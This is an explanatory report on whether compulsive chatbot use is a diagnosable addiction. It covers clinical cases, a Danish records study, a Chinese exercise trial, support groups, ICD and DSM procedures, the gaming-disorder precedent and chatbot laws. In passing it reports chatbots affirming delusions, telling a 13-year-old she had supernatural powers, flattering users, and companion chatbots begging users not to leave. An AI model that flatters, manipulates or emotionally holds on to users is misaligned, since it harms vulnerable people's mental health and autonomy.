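### Hailey

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) gives one of the few detailed accounts of compulsive chatbot use in a patient without delusions. The patient, "Hailey", is a Canadian in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. Medication and therapy kept both fairly well under control.

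In the summer of 2024 Hailey's boss suggested that staff use ChatGPT for emails to customers. Two years later she was using it for about 90% of her work emails, often asking for several rewrites to get the tone right. She uploaded a new partner's messages and asked whether he was losing interest. She also asked whether graduate schools would accept her and whether she and an ex-boyfriend would get back together. Eventually she told her therapist, without being asked, that she was worried about becoming dependent on ChatGPT.

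Some of this resembles impaired control. Hailey reached for ChatGPT without thinking, and kept asking it to predict the results of her applications even though the answers made her more distressed. She had once written good essays in a few hours, but now stared at the screen. When her therapist asked whether she had lost the skill or the confidence, she decided it was mostly the confidence.

But Hailey would probably not meet the ICD-11 requirements for gaming disorder if a clinician applied them to chatbots. Armstrong doesn't say how many hours a day Hailey used ChatGPT or describe repeated failed attempts to quit. Hailey used it several times a day during a break-up or while applying to graduate schools, but could go for days without it when her life was calmer. She kept her friends, and Armstrong reports no significant functional impairment. Armstrong doesn't argue that she had an internet-use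 disorder.

Anxiety explains much of Hailey's behaviour. Anxious people often seek reassurance, which calms them for a while but helps to keep the anxiety going. A friend would eventually tire of being asked whether a text message sounded too eager, but ChatGPT always answered. Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter people, so she told it to be blunt. When it warned her that a reply would be hard to read, she believed the reply more, but then asked for reassurance about that too.

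The case offers little evidence about treatment. Hailey was already in therapy, where she challenged her doubts by remembering what she had managed before using ChatGPT. Armstrong used no standard measure of Hailey's reliance on it and doesn't report whether that reliance fell.

A single case can show that a pattern of behaviour occurs and in what order it developed, but not how common it is or what would have happened to the same patient without a chatbot. One case could refute the claim that chatbot addiction never happens, but Hailey's doesn't. The clinician would have to confirm repeated failures to stop and serious impairment as a result, and show that no other disorder explained them better.

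### Five virtual lovers

*ChatGPT Addiction* (Lin, 2024) described a patient who comes closer in one respect, because his work and sleep suffered. According to Vasiliu, he was a 50-year-old man with a history of depression and no earlier addictions. He gave ChatGPT the looks and personality of a female idol he admired, and added details through daily roleplay. He ended up with five virtual lovers, all modelled on her, and spent about two hours a day with them.

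The man kept using ChatGPT. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the five lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters, and he ruled out any talk of love. He gradually improved over the next ten days.

Despite the title, this is weak evidence of addiction. His two hours a day are half of what Maya, the invented translator, spends with her chatbot. Vasiliu's summary mentions no failed attempt to cut down. The man's infatuation with the real idol may have been the main problem, with ChatGPT making it worse. He changed his habits quickly once he had a plan, which suggests he still had a good deal of control. Ten days is too short to know whether the change lasted.

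### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Case reports depend on a clinician finding a patient unusual enough to write about. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) instead searched the records of a whole psychiatric service, which covers the Central Denmark Region and its about 1.4 million inhabitants.

The researchers included all 53,974 patients who had contact with the service between September 2022 and June 2025, and searched 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings supplied by ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients.

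The main problem was delusions in 11 of the 38 patients, suicidality or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. The other categories, including mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression and anxiety, each had fewer than five patients, and privacy rules kept the researchers from giving exact numbers.

The researchers had no category for addiction, and they mention compulsive use only in connection with obsessions, which some patients tried to relieve by using a chatbot. Their instructions for identifying harm gave examples such as feeding a delusion, checking in OCD and asking about suicide methods, but not losing control of chatbot use. A patient like Tom, the invented student who chats until three in the morning, could have been classified under depression or "other symptoms", or missed. The search would also have missed notes that mentioned only Character.AI or Replika.

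The 38 patients are about one in 1,400 of those treated, but this isn't a rate of harm, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* calls the cases "only the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, but the notes can't show how many cases there are in total or how many involve addiction. The notes also describe 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, such as for company when they were lonely.

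The researchers acknowledge that the notes can't show that chatbots made anyone worse. Fortune reported that increased chatbot use may worsen delusions and mania, but the researchers didn't measure how much anyone used a chatbot. Østergaard advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious, which is still sensible because a doctor can reasonably warn a vulnerable patient before anyone has proved the risk.

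### Telling addiction from other disorders

A person can spend all night with a chatbot because of delusions, mania, OCD or depression. A clinician would distinguish these from addiction by looking at why the person keeps using the chatbot, what else has changed, and what happens to that use when the other illness improves.

Someone with a delusion may use a chatbot heavily because they believe its messages have a special meaning. Treuer and Incze describe a 30-year-old software developer with a sick toddler, a demanding job and an unhappy marriage. She began confiding in a chatbot, and over several months she came to use it for several hours a day, often late at night. Its replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from her husband that she became convinced he was secretly writing them. Later she felt that it knew her thoughts before she typed them.

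Treuer and Incze discuss her case in terms of behavioural addiction, and her rising use, lost sleep and withdrawal from her husband fit that description. However, they report no attempt to cut down, and at first she thought the chatbot was helping her. She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, sleep, psychotherapy, less chatbot use and an explanation of how AI works. Because she received all of these together, nobody can say how much cutting her chatbot use helped.

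In her case the heavy use came before the delusion, but the order can be reversed. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who was referred for treatment because he was withdrawn and believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His time online then increased from a few hours of gaming and social media to most evenings alone with a chatbot. His heavy chatbot use looks more like a consequence of psychosis than a cause. Patients who have no delusions at the first appointment may still be at risk, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* warns that compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people may come before a more serious breakdown.

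In mania, a person has unusual energy, racing thoughts and little need for sleep, and a chatbot is available to talk all night. After a late night of chatbot use, a manic person may feel wonderful the next day, while someone with an addiction is usually exhausted. Mania also tends to change the rest of a person's behaviour, including speech, spending and plans, and the extra chatbot use should fall as the episode ends.

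*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of bizarre behaviour and total insomnia. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, and the mania cleared within three weeks of treatment that included the antipsychotic olanzapine. She had been lonely, and later said that she used to talk to the chatbot for five hours a night, "like a replacement friend". Bipolar disorder explains the mania but may not explain all three months of messages. Her parents had also confiscated her phone, so the case doesn't show whether she would have stopped using the chatbot by herself once she recovered.

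A clue to OCD is whether the patient uses the chatbot as a ritual to get reassurance. Therapy for OCD teaches patients to tolerate doubt without performing the ritual. A patient who only stops using ChatGPT may start searching Google or questioning their partner instead, which would suggest the chatbot was not the main problem.

Depression may be the hardest condition to separate from addiction. It can keep people awake, make seeing friends feel like too much effort and take the pleasure out of hobbies, while using a chatbot takes little effort. A clinician would want to know whether hobbies stopped being fun before the chatbot use began or were crowded out by it. Eagerness is another clue, because a depressed person often takes little pleasure in anything, including the chatbot, while someone with an addiction may feel excited only about the next session. But people can come to want a chatbot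 without enjoying it, so eagerness is a less decisive clue than what happens to the chatbot use once the depression lifts.

These conditions also occur together, so a clinician may need to treat two problems. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends asking patients which chatbots they use, why, how often, and how this affects their work and relationships. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* has five headings: AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. None of them mentions loss of control, so a clinician who suspects addiction would also need to ask about attempts to stop.

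### Borrowed treatments

Vasiliu says that nobody has validated a treatment for problematic chatbot use, but that recommendations for social media and internet addiction "can be safely extrapolated" to it. "Safely" seems optimistic, since a method that helps someone addicted to social media might not help someone whose chatbot is also their only confidant.

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which psychologists use for gambling, gaming and many other problems, is an obvious treatment to try. The therapist helps the patient identify the situations, thoughts and feelings that lead to the behaviour, and practise responding differently. Tom might notice that he opens the app when he gets into bed and thinks about his failed courses. He could charge his phone in the kitchen, plan something else for eleven o'clock and test his belief that he can't sleep without talking to the chatbot. If he slipped,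 he and the therapist would work out what had led to it.

Motivational interviewing is for people who are unsure about changing. The therapist asks what they like about the behaviour, what problems it causes them and what they want from life, rather than lecturing them. It might suit people who are attached to a chatbot, because they can admit that the chatbot comforts them without having to defend their use of it.

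*Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the plan for a randomised trial in which a chatbot will use motivational interviewing to treat gaming and social media addiction. That might work well for gamers, but a chatbot would be an awkward choice for treating a teenager who can't stop talking to chatbots. The published plan contains no results.

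Limiting access is simpler, and families can do it without a therapist. But sudden removal may cause grief or withdrawal, according to *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*. Arranging other support first would be wise for someone who relies on a chatbot for company. During acute psychosis, however, a chatbot may be reinforcing a delusion, and the report on substance-induced mania suggests that clinicians discuss with these patients a plan to restrict access while they are ill.

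Psychiatrists discussed AI at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting in May 2026. In Psychiatric Times' *Assessing and Treating Digital Behavioral Addictions* (2026), Hector Colon-Rivera, a psychiatrist who spoke at the meeting, warned that people might come to depend on AI for things they used to do themselves. He feared this could harm their memory, creativity and confidence, and gave the example of writers and musicians who struggle to work without AI. He was mostly concerned about people relying too much on AI for thinking, rather than people who can't stop using it. Despite its title, the article doesn't describe any treatments.

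An earlier commentary, Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), was more pessimistic, describing chatbot dependence as "probably lifelong and difficult to cure". It cites no study that followed dependent users over time. Chatbots had been widely available for only about three years, and some of the teenagers on Reddit had already lost interest in theirs.

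Private clinics that sell treatment for AI addiction have a commercial interest in the label. They may still help people, but their advertisements are not evidence that the condition exists or that their treatment works.

### Exercise for Chinese students

In *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a treatment. In July 2025 they surveyed students who often used AI and received 241 valid responses. The students rated 16 statements from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), covering difficulty controlling use, emotional dependence, reliance on AI for thinking, and social dependence.

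A total score of 40 to 55 counted as mild risk, 56 to 71 as moderate and 72 or more as severe. By this standard, 71 students were at mild risk, 20 at moderate risk and none at severe risk, so 91 (38%) were at some risk. These 91 reported more damage to their studies, social lives, health, hobbies and mood than the other students.

These cut-offs are easy to reach. A student who chose the middle answer to every question would score 48 and count as at risk. To support the threshold of 40, the researchers had a computer divide the scores into two groups, and the midpoint between the group averages was 42. But the computer would have produced two groups even if nobody was addicted, because it had been told to. The questionnaire also defined AI to include services that select content by algorithm, so a student hooked on short videos could score highly without using a chatbot much. The researchers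 describe the categories as levels of risk, not diagnoses.

They then invited the at-risk students to join a six-month exercise programme, and 32 completed it. The students chose a sport, such as basketball, swimming or street dance, and trained three times a week for 90 minutes, with coaches at the weekend sessions. The researchers checked the students' reports against the university's exercise records. They excluded two students from the analysis, writing in one passage that the two had not exercised hard enough and in another that their reports didn't match the records.

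The table gives the average scores of the remaining 30. Higher scores are worse.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI use (16–80) | 48.87 | 34.50 |
| Harm to learning and work | 9.57 | 6.73 |
| Harm to social life | 7.63 | 5.27 |
| Harm to physical health | 8.20 | 5.80 |
| Harm to hobbies | 8.45 | 6.05 |
| Harm to emotional state | 8.27 | 5.80 |

All 24 students at mild risk returned to the normal range, as did one of the six at moderate risk. The other five moved down to mild risk. In total, 25 of the 30 students returned to the normal range, which would be a remarkable success rate for any addiction treatment.

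But there was no control group, so we can't tell how many would have improved anyway. People chosen for high scores tend to score lower the next time, because some of them were having an unusually bad week. If we assume a correlation of 0.7 between students' scores in two surveys, this effect alone would account for about 3 of the 14 points by which the AI score fell. The rest could be due to exercise, new friends, attention from coaches or a different workload in January than in July. The students also knew what the researchers hoped to find, because the questionnaire asked whether they thought exercise could correct AI addiction.

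The students also improved by strangely similar amounts, since people rarely respond so uniformly to any treatment. The published statistics for learning and work imply an average improvement of 2.8 points, with a standard deviation of only about 0.4. Nearly all the students must have improved by almost the same amount, although they did different sports and started with different levels of difficulty.

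Hu and colleagues call their findings preliminary and ask for more rigorous trials. A better trial would randomly assign students to start exercising now or in six months. Exercise is cheap and good for most people, so a doctor could reasonably suggest it to someone like Tom without waiting for such a trial. But none of the 30 students was at severe risk or had been diagnosed with an addiction, so the study provides little evidence about whether exercise would be enough for him.

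### Support groups

Some people have organised their own help. Aspen Deguzman, an 18-year-old from California, used to lie awake talking to bots on Character.AI and forget about schoolwork. Deguzman founded a recovery forum on Reddit, which had more than 800 members when 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups* described it. Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, a self-help fellowship, also welcomes people with AI addiction.

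Such a group can reassure people that they aren't alone. Nathan, another former Character.AI user, realised he had a problem when, at a sleepover, he wished he could leave his friends to talk to the bots. He deleted the app the next morning. At the time, he said, Reddit users criticised people who quit, and he wondered whether he had misunderstood his own experience. He later went back to the app for a few months before deleting it again.

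Nobody has shown that the groups help people recover. Members can share strategies like those the UBC researchers counted, but they can't examine each other for depression or mania. Some members count their hours or days "clean", which may help someone who needs to quit completely but could make a harmless chat feel like a relapse. The moderators of the Human Line Project's Discord group say it doesn't replace therapy, according to Michigan Public (2026).

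Several people told 404 Media that they had joined online groups because therapists didn't take them seriously or because they didn't know where else to go. One of them was David, a 40-year-old web developer from Michigan, who sometimes spent eight hours of a working day on chatbots. He went to a client meeting with an unfinished project and cancelled plans with his wife to stay in his office and type. He could stop for a week or two, but then "a light switch gets flipped" and he would start again.

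David's account comes closer to the ICD-11 requirements for gaming disorder than Hailey's case or Lin's. He described repeated relapses, damage to his work and marriage, and a year in which chatbots derailed his life. But he told this to a journalist, and no clinician has published an assessment of him. He said that when he raised the problem with his therapist a few years earlier, the therapist brushed him off.

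## What formal recognition would require and change

David's therapist might have found the problem harder to dismiss if it had been in a diagnostic manual. WHO decides what goes into the ICD, and the American Psychiatric Association decides what goes into the DSM. Either can recognise a disorder without the other, as WHO did with gaming disorder.

### Getting into the manuals

Anyone can propose a new disorder to WHO by creating an account on its website, according to a presentation to NCVHS (2023), the committee that advises the US government on health statistics. WHO explains on a help page that the proposer must attach the new entry to an existing one. Chatbot addiction would presumably go under disorders due to addictive behaviours, beside gambling and gaming. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) reports more than 18,000 proposals processed so far, so the fact that someone had proposed a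 diagnosis would not mean much.

Getting a proposal accepted is much harder. WHO relies on a network of about 300 experts from some 70 countries, who consider whether a change is scientifically and statistically sound and whether anyone has a use for it. In 2023 the network's medical and scientific committee made recommendations on only 56 proposals, double its earlier output. WHO makes small changes every year but saves changes that would disrupt health statistics, such as new categories, for a major release every five years.

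A smaller proposal would be to name chatbot addiction under 6C5Y, the residual category for other addictive behaviours, so that clinicians would know the code covered it. WHO accepts suggestions for synonyms and narrower terms within existing entries. It could probably make this change in an annual update, since no new category would be needed.

Saunders points out that ICD-11 lists hazardous gambling and hazardous gaming as health risk factors, separately from gambling disorder and gaming disorder. A similar category of hazardous chatbot use could cover people who put their health at risk but can still stop. It would be consistent with the call by doctors in The BMJ for clinicians to treat problematic use as a risk factor. But it could also include a great many people, since anyone who regularly loses sleep because of chatbot use is running some risk.

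The DSM has a similar system. Anyone can suggest a change, and the American Psychiatric Association revises the manual as evidence comes in instead of waiting for a new edition, according to its *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*. Most proposals need evidence that the change would make diagnosis more valid and that clinicians could apply it reliably and would find it useful. They must also consider the harm it might do. A steering committee judges the evidence, and if it is good enough, the association invites public comments before its Board of Trustees decides. One proposal open for comment in April 2026 clarified how clinicians rate the severity of autism, a much smaller change than adding a new disorder, according to the association.

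Chatbot addiction would be hard to diagnose reliably enough for formal recognition. Researchers would normally have two clinicians assess the same patients separately and check that they usually reached the same diagnosis. The closest test so far is the study by Morrin and colleagues, in which readers agreed only moderately on which written reports described compulsive use.

Neither organisation appears to have proposed the diagnosis in 2026. WHO came closest in January, when it supported an online workshop of more than 30 experts, organised by a research centre at Delft University of Technology. The participants recommended recognising generative AI use as "a public mental health concern" and monitoring its long-term effects, including emotional dependence, according to WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026). The recommendation is about how governments, health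 services and companies should respond to a technology. It covers people who use that technology without any trouble, and does not call for classifying chatbot addiction as an illness.

In the same month, the American Psychiatric Association announced its plans for the next DSM in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). The announcement doesn't mention chatbots, but it includes a subcommittee's suggestion to let clinicians make diagnoses at different levels of specificity. If the association adopted this, a psychiatrist might be able to diagnose an addictive behaviour in general and specify chatbot use, so the manual wouldn't need a new disorder for every new product.

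### How gaming became a disorder

Gaming disorder took decades to get into ICD-11. Most of the dates below come from *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025). Those for 2022 and 2024 come from WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* and Saunders.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Researchers publish the first reports of people harmed by excessive gaming |
| 2013 | The American Psychiatric Association lists internet gaming disorder for further study |
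| 2014 | WHO begins annual expert meetings on the subject |
| 2015 | WHO puts gaming disorder in a draft of ICD-11 |
| 2019 | The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopts ICD-11 |
| 2022 | ICD-11 takes effect |
| 2024 | WHO publishes its full diagnostic guide to mental disorders |

The draft started a public argument among researchers. According to Musetti and colleagues, most psychiatrists and clinically minded psychologists supported the diagnosis, while most opponents came from media psychology and thought the science too weak. Humphreys (2019) reports in *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, an article in WHO's own journal, that critics also feared overdiagnosis, stigma for gamers and a moral panic. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues now make much the same arguments about chatbots.

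According to *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder*, supporters replied that a diagnosis needn't affect the great majority of gamers and would give doctors a framework for helping the rest. Vladimir Poznyak, WHO's expert on addictive behaviours, told Humphreys that the decision reflected the conclusions of experts from more than 20 countries and a growing demand for treatment.

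That demand was easy to demonstrate. Susumu Higuchi's hospital had opened Japan's first internet addiction programme in 2011, and by 2019 the country had 84. Of the 269 patients his hospital was seeing for internet addiction, 241 were mainly addicted to games and almost three-quarters were students. In Geneva, Sophia Achab had treated a 22-year-old man who had dropped out of school two years earlier, refused to leave his room, played for 18 hours a day and had blood clots in his legs from sitting still.

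Nobody has described a comparable group of chatbot patients. Individual cases such as Hailey, who asked ChatGPT to rewrite her emails, and the man with five virtual lovers are much weaker evidence than a hospital's 241 cases. This would probably be the largest gap in any proposal to WHO. The lack of a diagnosis can't fully explain it, since Higuchi and Achab were treating gamers years before WHO recognised gaming disorder. But Higuchi's programme began about three decades after the first reports of harmful gaming, and ChatGPT is four years old.

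WHO recognised gaming disorder before researchers agreed about it, and they still don't agree. Musetti and colleagues describe a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore which concluded that gaming problems were better explained as a result of other disorders, especially mood disorders and ADHD. But brain studies have found similarities with gambling and drug addiction. In one, differences in brain connections related to craving for games disappeared after successful treatment.

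When researchers reassessed people with gaming disorder a year later, the diagnosis had changed for 60% of them. Many of these cases were mild, which may explain the result, and people do recover from real illnesses. Still, if a diagnosis often goes away within a year, clinicians should be wary of giving it to teenagers quickly, particularly when some teenagers on Reddit stopped using Character.AI as soon as they had made new friends.

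### What the gaming diagnosis changed

The clearest effects of recognising gaming disorder have been on research. WHO is running an international project to develop screening questions and diagnostic interviews for gaming and gambling disorders. Researchers have translated and tested more of the existing questionnaires. Musetti and colleagues say the debate has moved from logical objections towards data.

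However, a shared definition of internet gaming disorder has not produced a shared estimate of how common it is. Higuchi and others reviewed surveys of the disorder and found rates from 0.7% to 27.5%, although the nine DSM-5 criteria had been available for several years by then. Agreed criteria for chatbot addiction would be useful, but they wouldn't by themselves resolve the gap between estimates of one in 20 and one in three.

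It is much less clear whether the diagnosis has brought gamers better treatment or more stigma. Comparing patient numbers before and after 2019 wouldn't settle it, because the numbers were already rising and within a year the pandemic was keeping young people at home with their consoles. Countries also adopted ICD-11 at different speeds. According to WHO, 132 countries were at some stage of implementing it in May 2026, and they may go on using ICD-10, the previous edition, for as long as they need to. A careful study could compare countries that introduced the new diagnosis early with similar ones that introduced it late. Until someone does this, critics' warnings about stigma and clinicians' promises of better care are mostly predictions.

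The drawback of the DSM's more cautious route is that a condition can remain under study for years. In 2019 Charles O'Brien, who had chaired the committee that listed internet gaming disorder for further study, told Humphreys that the listing was under review and could change. The disorder is still listed for further study. A similar listing for chatbot addiction might encourage research without leading to a decision for a decade or more.

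### Social media is still waiting

Social media addiction is the more discouraging precedent for quick recognition. Researchers have studied it for much longer than chatbot addiction, and many of them want it classified as a behavioural addiction, but neither manual gives it its own diagnosis. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, cite prevalence estimates ranging from 3.5% to 25% and attribute the range to the lack of agreed criteria.

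Chatbot research lacks studies like one on social media use in which psychiatrists in China interviewed teenagers and their families. The teenagers included 81 patients who used social media for at least 40 hours a week and met the ICD-11 requirements for gaming disorder, adapted to social media. The researchers compared them with 81 regular users and 81 teenagers who didn't use social media regularly, and tested whether the DSM's nine gaming criteria would identify the same patients.

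The DSM rule identified 79 of the 81 patients and none of the teenagers without a regular habit. But 13 of the 81 regular users also qualified for the diagnosis, none of whom met the ICD-11 requirements. Some of the 13 may have had milder problems, since the psychiatrists judged nine of the regular users to be at least mildly ill. Even so, whether a teenager was diagnosed would depend partly on which manual the psychiatrist used.

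Diagnosis is probably harder than these figures suggest. The patients spent an average of 50 hours a week on social media and the regular users 19, so the groups were easy to tell apart. Xie and colleagues also excluded anyone with depression, an anxiety disorder or another psychiatric condition. This made the comparison cleaner but removed the people a doctor would find hardest to classify.

The study also compared the social media patients with 81 gaming patients and found no significant differences in core symptoms, impairment or severity. This supports the argument that compulsive social media use is a real disorder, but weakens the argument for giving it a separate name. One diagnosis might cover both conditions, and perhaps compulsive chatbot use as well.

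### What patients might gain

One practical argument for recognition is that it could make treatment easier to fund. WHO lists reimbursement and health financing among the uses of ICD-11, and an insurer or health service may be reluctant to pay for treating a condition that has no code. Many people who struggle with chatbots would already qualify for help with depression or anxiety. A new diagnosis would matter most to someone like David if he turned out to have no other disorder, because his therapist would now have to use a vague residual code.

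The effect of recognition would also depend on where a patient lives. American clinicians still use codes based on ICD-10 for DSM diagnoses, so a new entry in ICD-11 might not help their patients for years.

Recognition could also lead more therapists to take people like David seriously. Medical students learn the disorders in the manuals, and a doctor who had learned about this one might ask a sleepless student what he was doing at three in the morning. Before ICD-11 took effect, Higuchi said that the lack of a clear definition for gaming problems made it harder to develop treatments, make policy and monitor the problem. The muddled scales for AI dependence suggest that the same is true of chatbots.

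Short of full recognition, the DSM could list chatbot addiction as a condition for further study. Researchers would then have one provisional set of criteria to test and could cite the listing in grant applications. This would avoid telling patients they had an established disorder before anyone knew whether it was one.

### What could go wrong

A diagnosis can also do harm, most obviously when it is wrong. A hurried doctor might take Doug Kitchen at his word when he says he is probably addicted, and Kitchen could then feel ashamed of something he believes saved his life. Strict criteria would reduce such mistakes, but parents, teachers and journalists would apply them too, not just psychiatrists.

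Formal recognition could reduce stigma or increase it. The teenagers who wrote about feeling guilty might be relieved to learn that they had a recognised problem and weren't simply weak. Others might hide their chatbot use from a doctor for fear of the label. Research on gaming could have shown which reaction is more common, but the evidence is thin.

Doctors might also stop looking for other problems once they had found an addiction. The Danish patients whose chatbot use seemed harmful mostly had other serious conditions, and treating a manic patient for chatbot addiction would be dangerous. The ICD-11 rules for gaming disorder require clinicians to rule out a manic episode, among other explanations, and a chatbot diagnosis could have the same safeguard. It would work more reliably in a specialist clinic than in a ten-minute appointment with a family doctor.

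Critics of recognition may add that it shifts blame from the product to the user. If addiction is an illness, companies may well argue that their chatbots are fine for healthy people and that the rest need treatment. But the games industry opposed the recognition of gaming disorder. When WHO recognised it, the Entertainment Software Association, an American trade group, insisted that "common sense and objective research prove video games are not addictive" and urged WHO to reverse course. European game developers raised similar concerns. Both groups evidently expected the diagnosis to hurt the industry, which makes sense, because a company has more to explain if its product can cause a recognised addiction than if customers simply use it too much.

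### The case for waiting

The September 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times is part of a series by the psychiatrist Allen Frances, a former chair of the DSM-IV task force (Webb, 2026, *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy*). The commentary compares AI companies to drug cartels, describes users who objected to a less engaging version of ChatGPT as people who "needed their fix", and warns that dependence on chatbots could end in "species suicide".

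Psychiatric Times calls it "far too early" to consider adding chatbot addiction, or chatbot-induced psychosis, mania and eating disorders, to either diagnostic manual, because researchers had done very few systematic studies of chatbots' psychiatric effects. It recommends that clinicians ask patients about chatbots, advises against chatbot therapy or companionship for anyone under 18, and favours lawsuits, publicity and age limits to pressure the companies.

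The evidence has improved since then, with the UBC study, the experiment on giving up AI for two weeks and the search of Danish records. But none of these followed people with a clinically confirmed addiction, so the objection is only slightly weaker.

Clinicians can ask about chatbot use without waiting for the World Health Organization or the American Psychiatric Association to recognise a disorder. In June 2026 the American Psychological Association, which represents psychologists and does not publish the DSM, issued a guide to using AI safely for mental health. *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the guide tells patients to limit their use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or time with other people. The article also advises clinicians to ask about chatbots and watch for signs of dependency. A therapist who had followed that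 advice would not have brushed David off, whether or not he had a disorder.

### Laws without a diagnosis

Governments can regulate a product without deciding that its heaviest users are ill. In April 2026, the American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation in the US, asked Congress for stronger safeguards on chatbots in mental health care (*AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*, 2026).

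American states have moved faster than Congress. Their legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) found that few jurisdictions worldwide had adopted measures specifically for chatbots.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed because an operator broke the law can sue. These requirements don't depend on a diagnosis, but the reminders are a mild remedy for compulsive use. Tom, the invented student who chats from eleven at night until three, would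 see one reminder, at two in the morning, only if the company knew he was under 18.

China's internet regulator proposed going further in December 2025, in draft rules for AI services that imitate people. Under the draft, companies could not make addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. They would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and to intervene when someone showed signs of dependence. To obey that last rule, a company would have to decide which of its users are dependent. Psychiatrists have no agreed criteria for this, so two companies could set very different thresholds. A clinical definition would help lawmakers here, even if nobody used it to diagnose patients.

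Courts can also act without a diagnosis. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, by ten votes to two in K.G.M. v. Meta. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said that the design of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her and led to depression, a distorted view of her body and suicidal thoughts. The case concerned features such as notifications, likes, autoplay and endless feeds, rather than other users' posts. Meta has to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million, according to Chestnut Health Systems' *The Invisible Hand of AI Addiction* (2026).

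The jurors reached that verdict although neither manual contains a diagnosis of social media addiction. They had to decide whether two companies were responsible for one woman's injuries, not whether a pattern of behaviour is a disorder, so their verdict is not scientific evidence that it is one. A similar case about a chatbot might be simpler in one respect. Lawyers suing a social network have to separate its design from what its users write, but the company's own product generates a companion chatbot's messages, including those begging someone not to leave.
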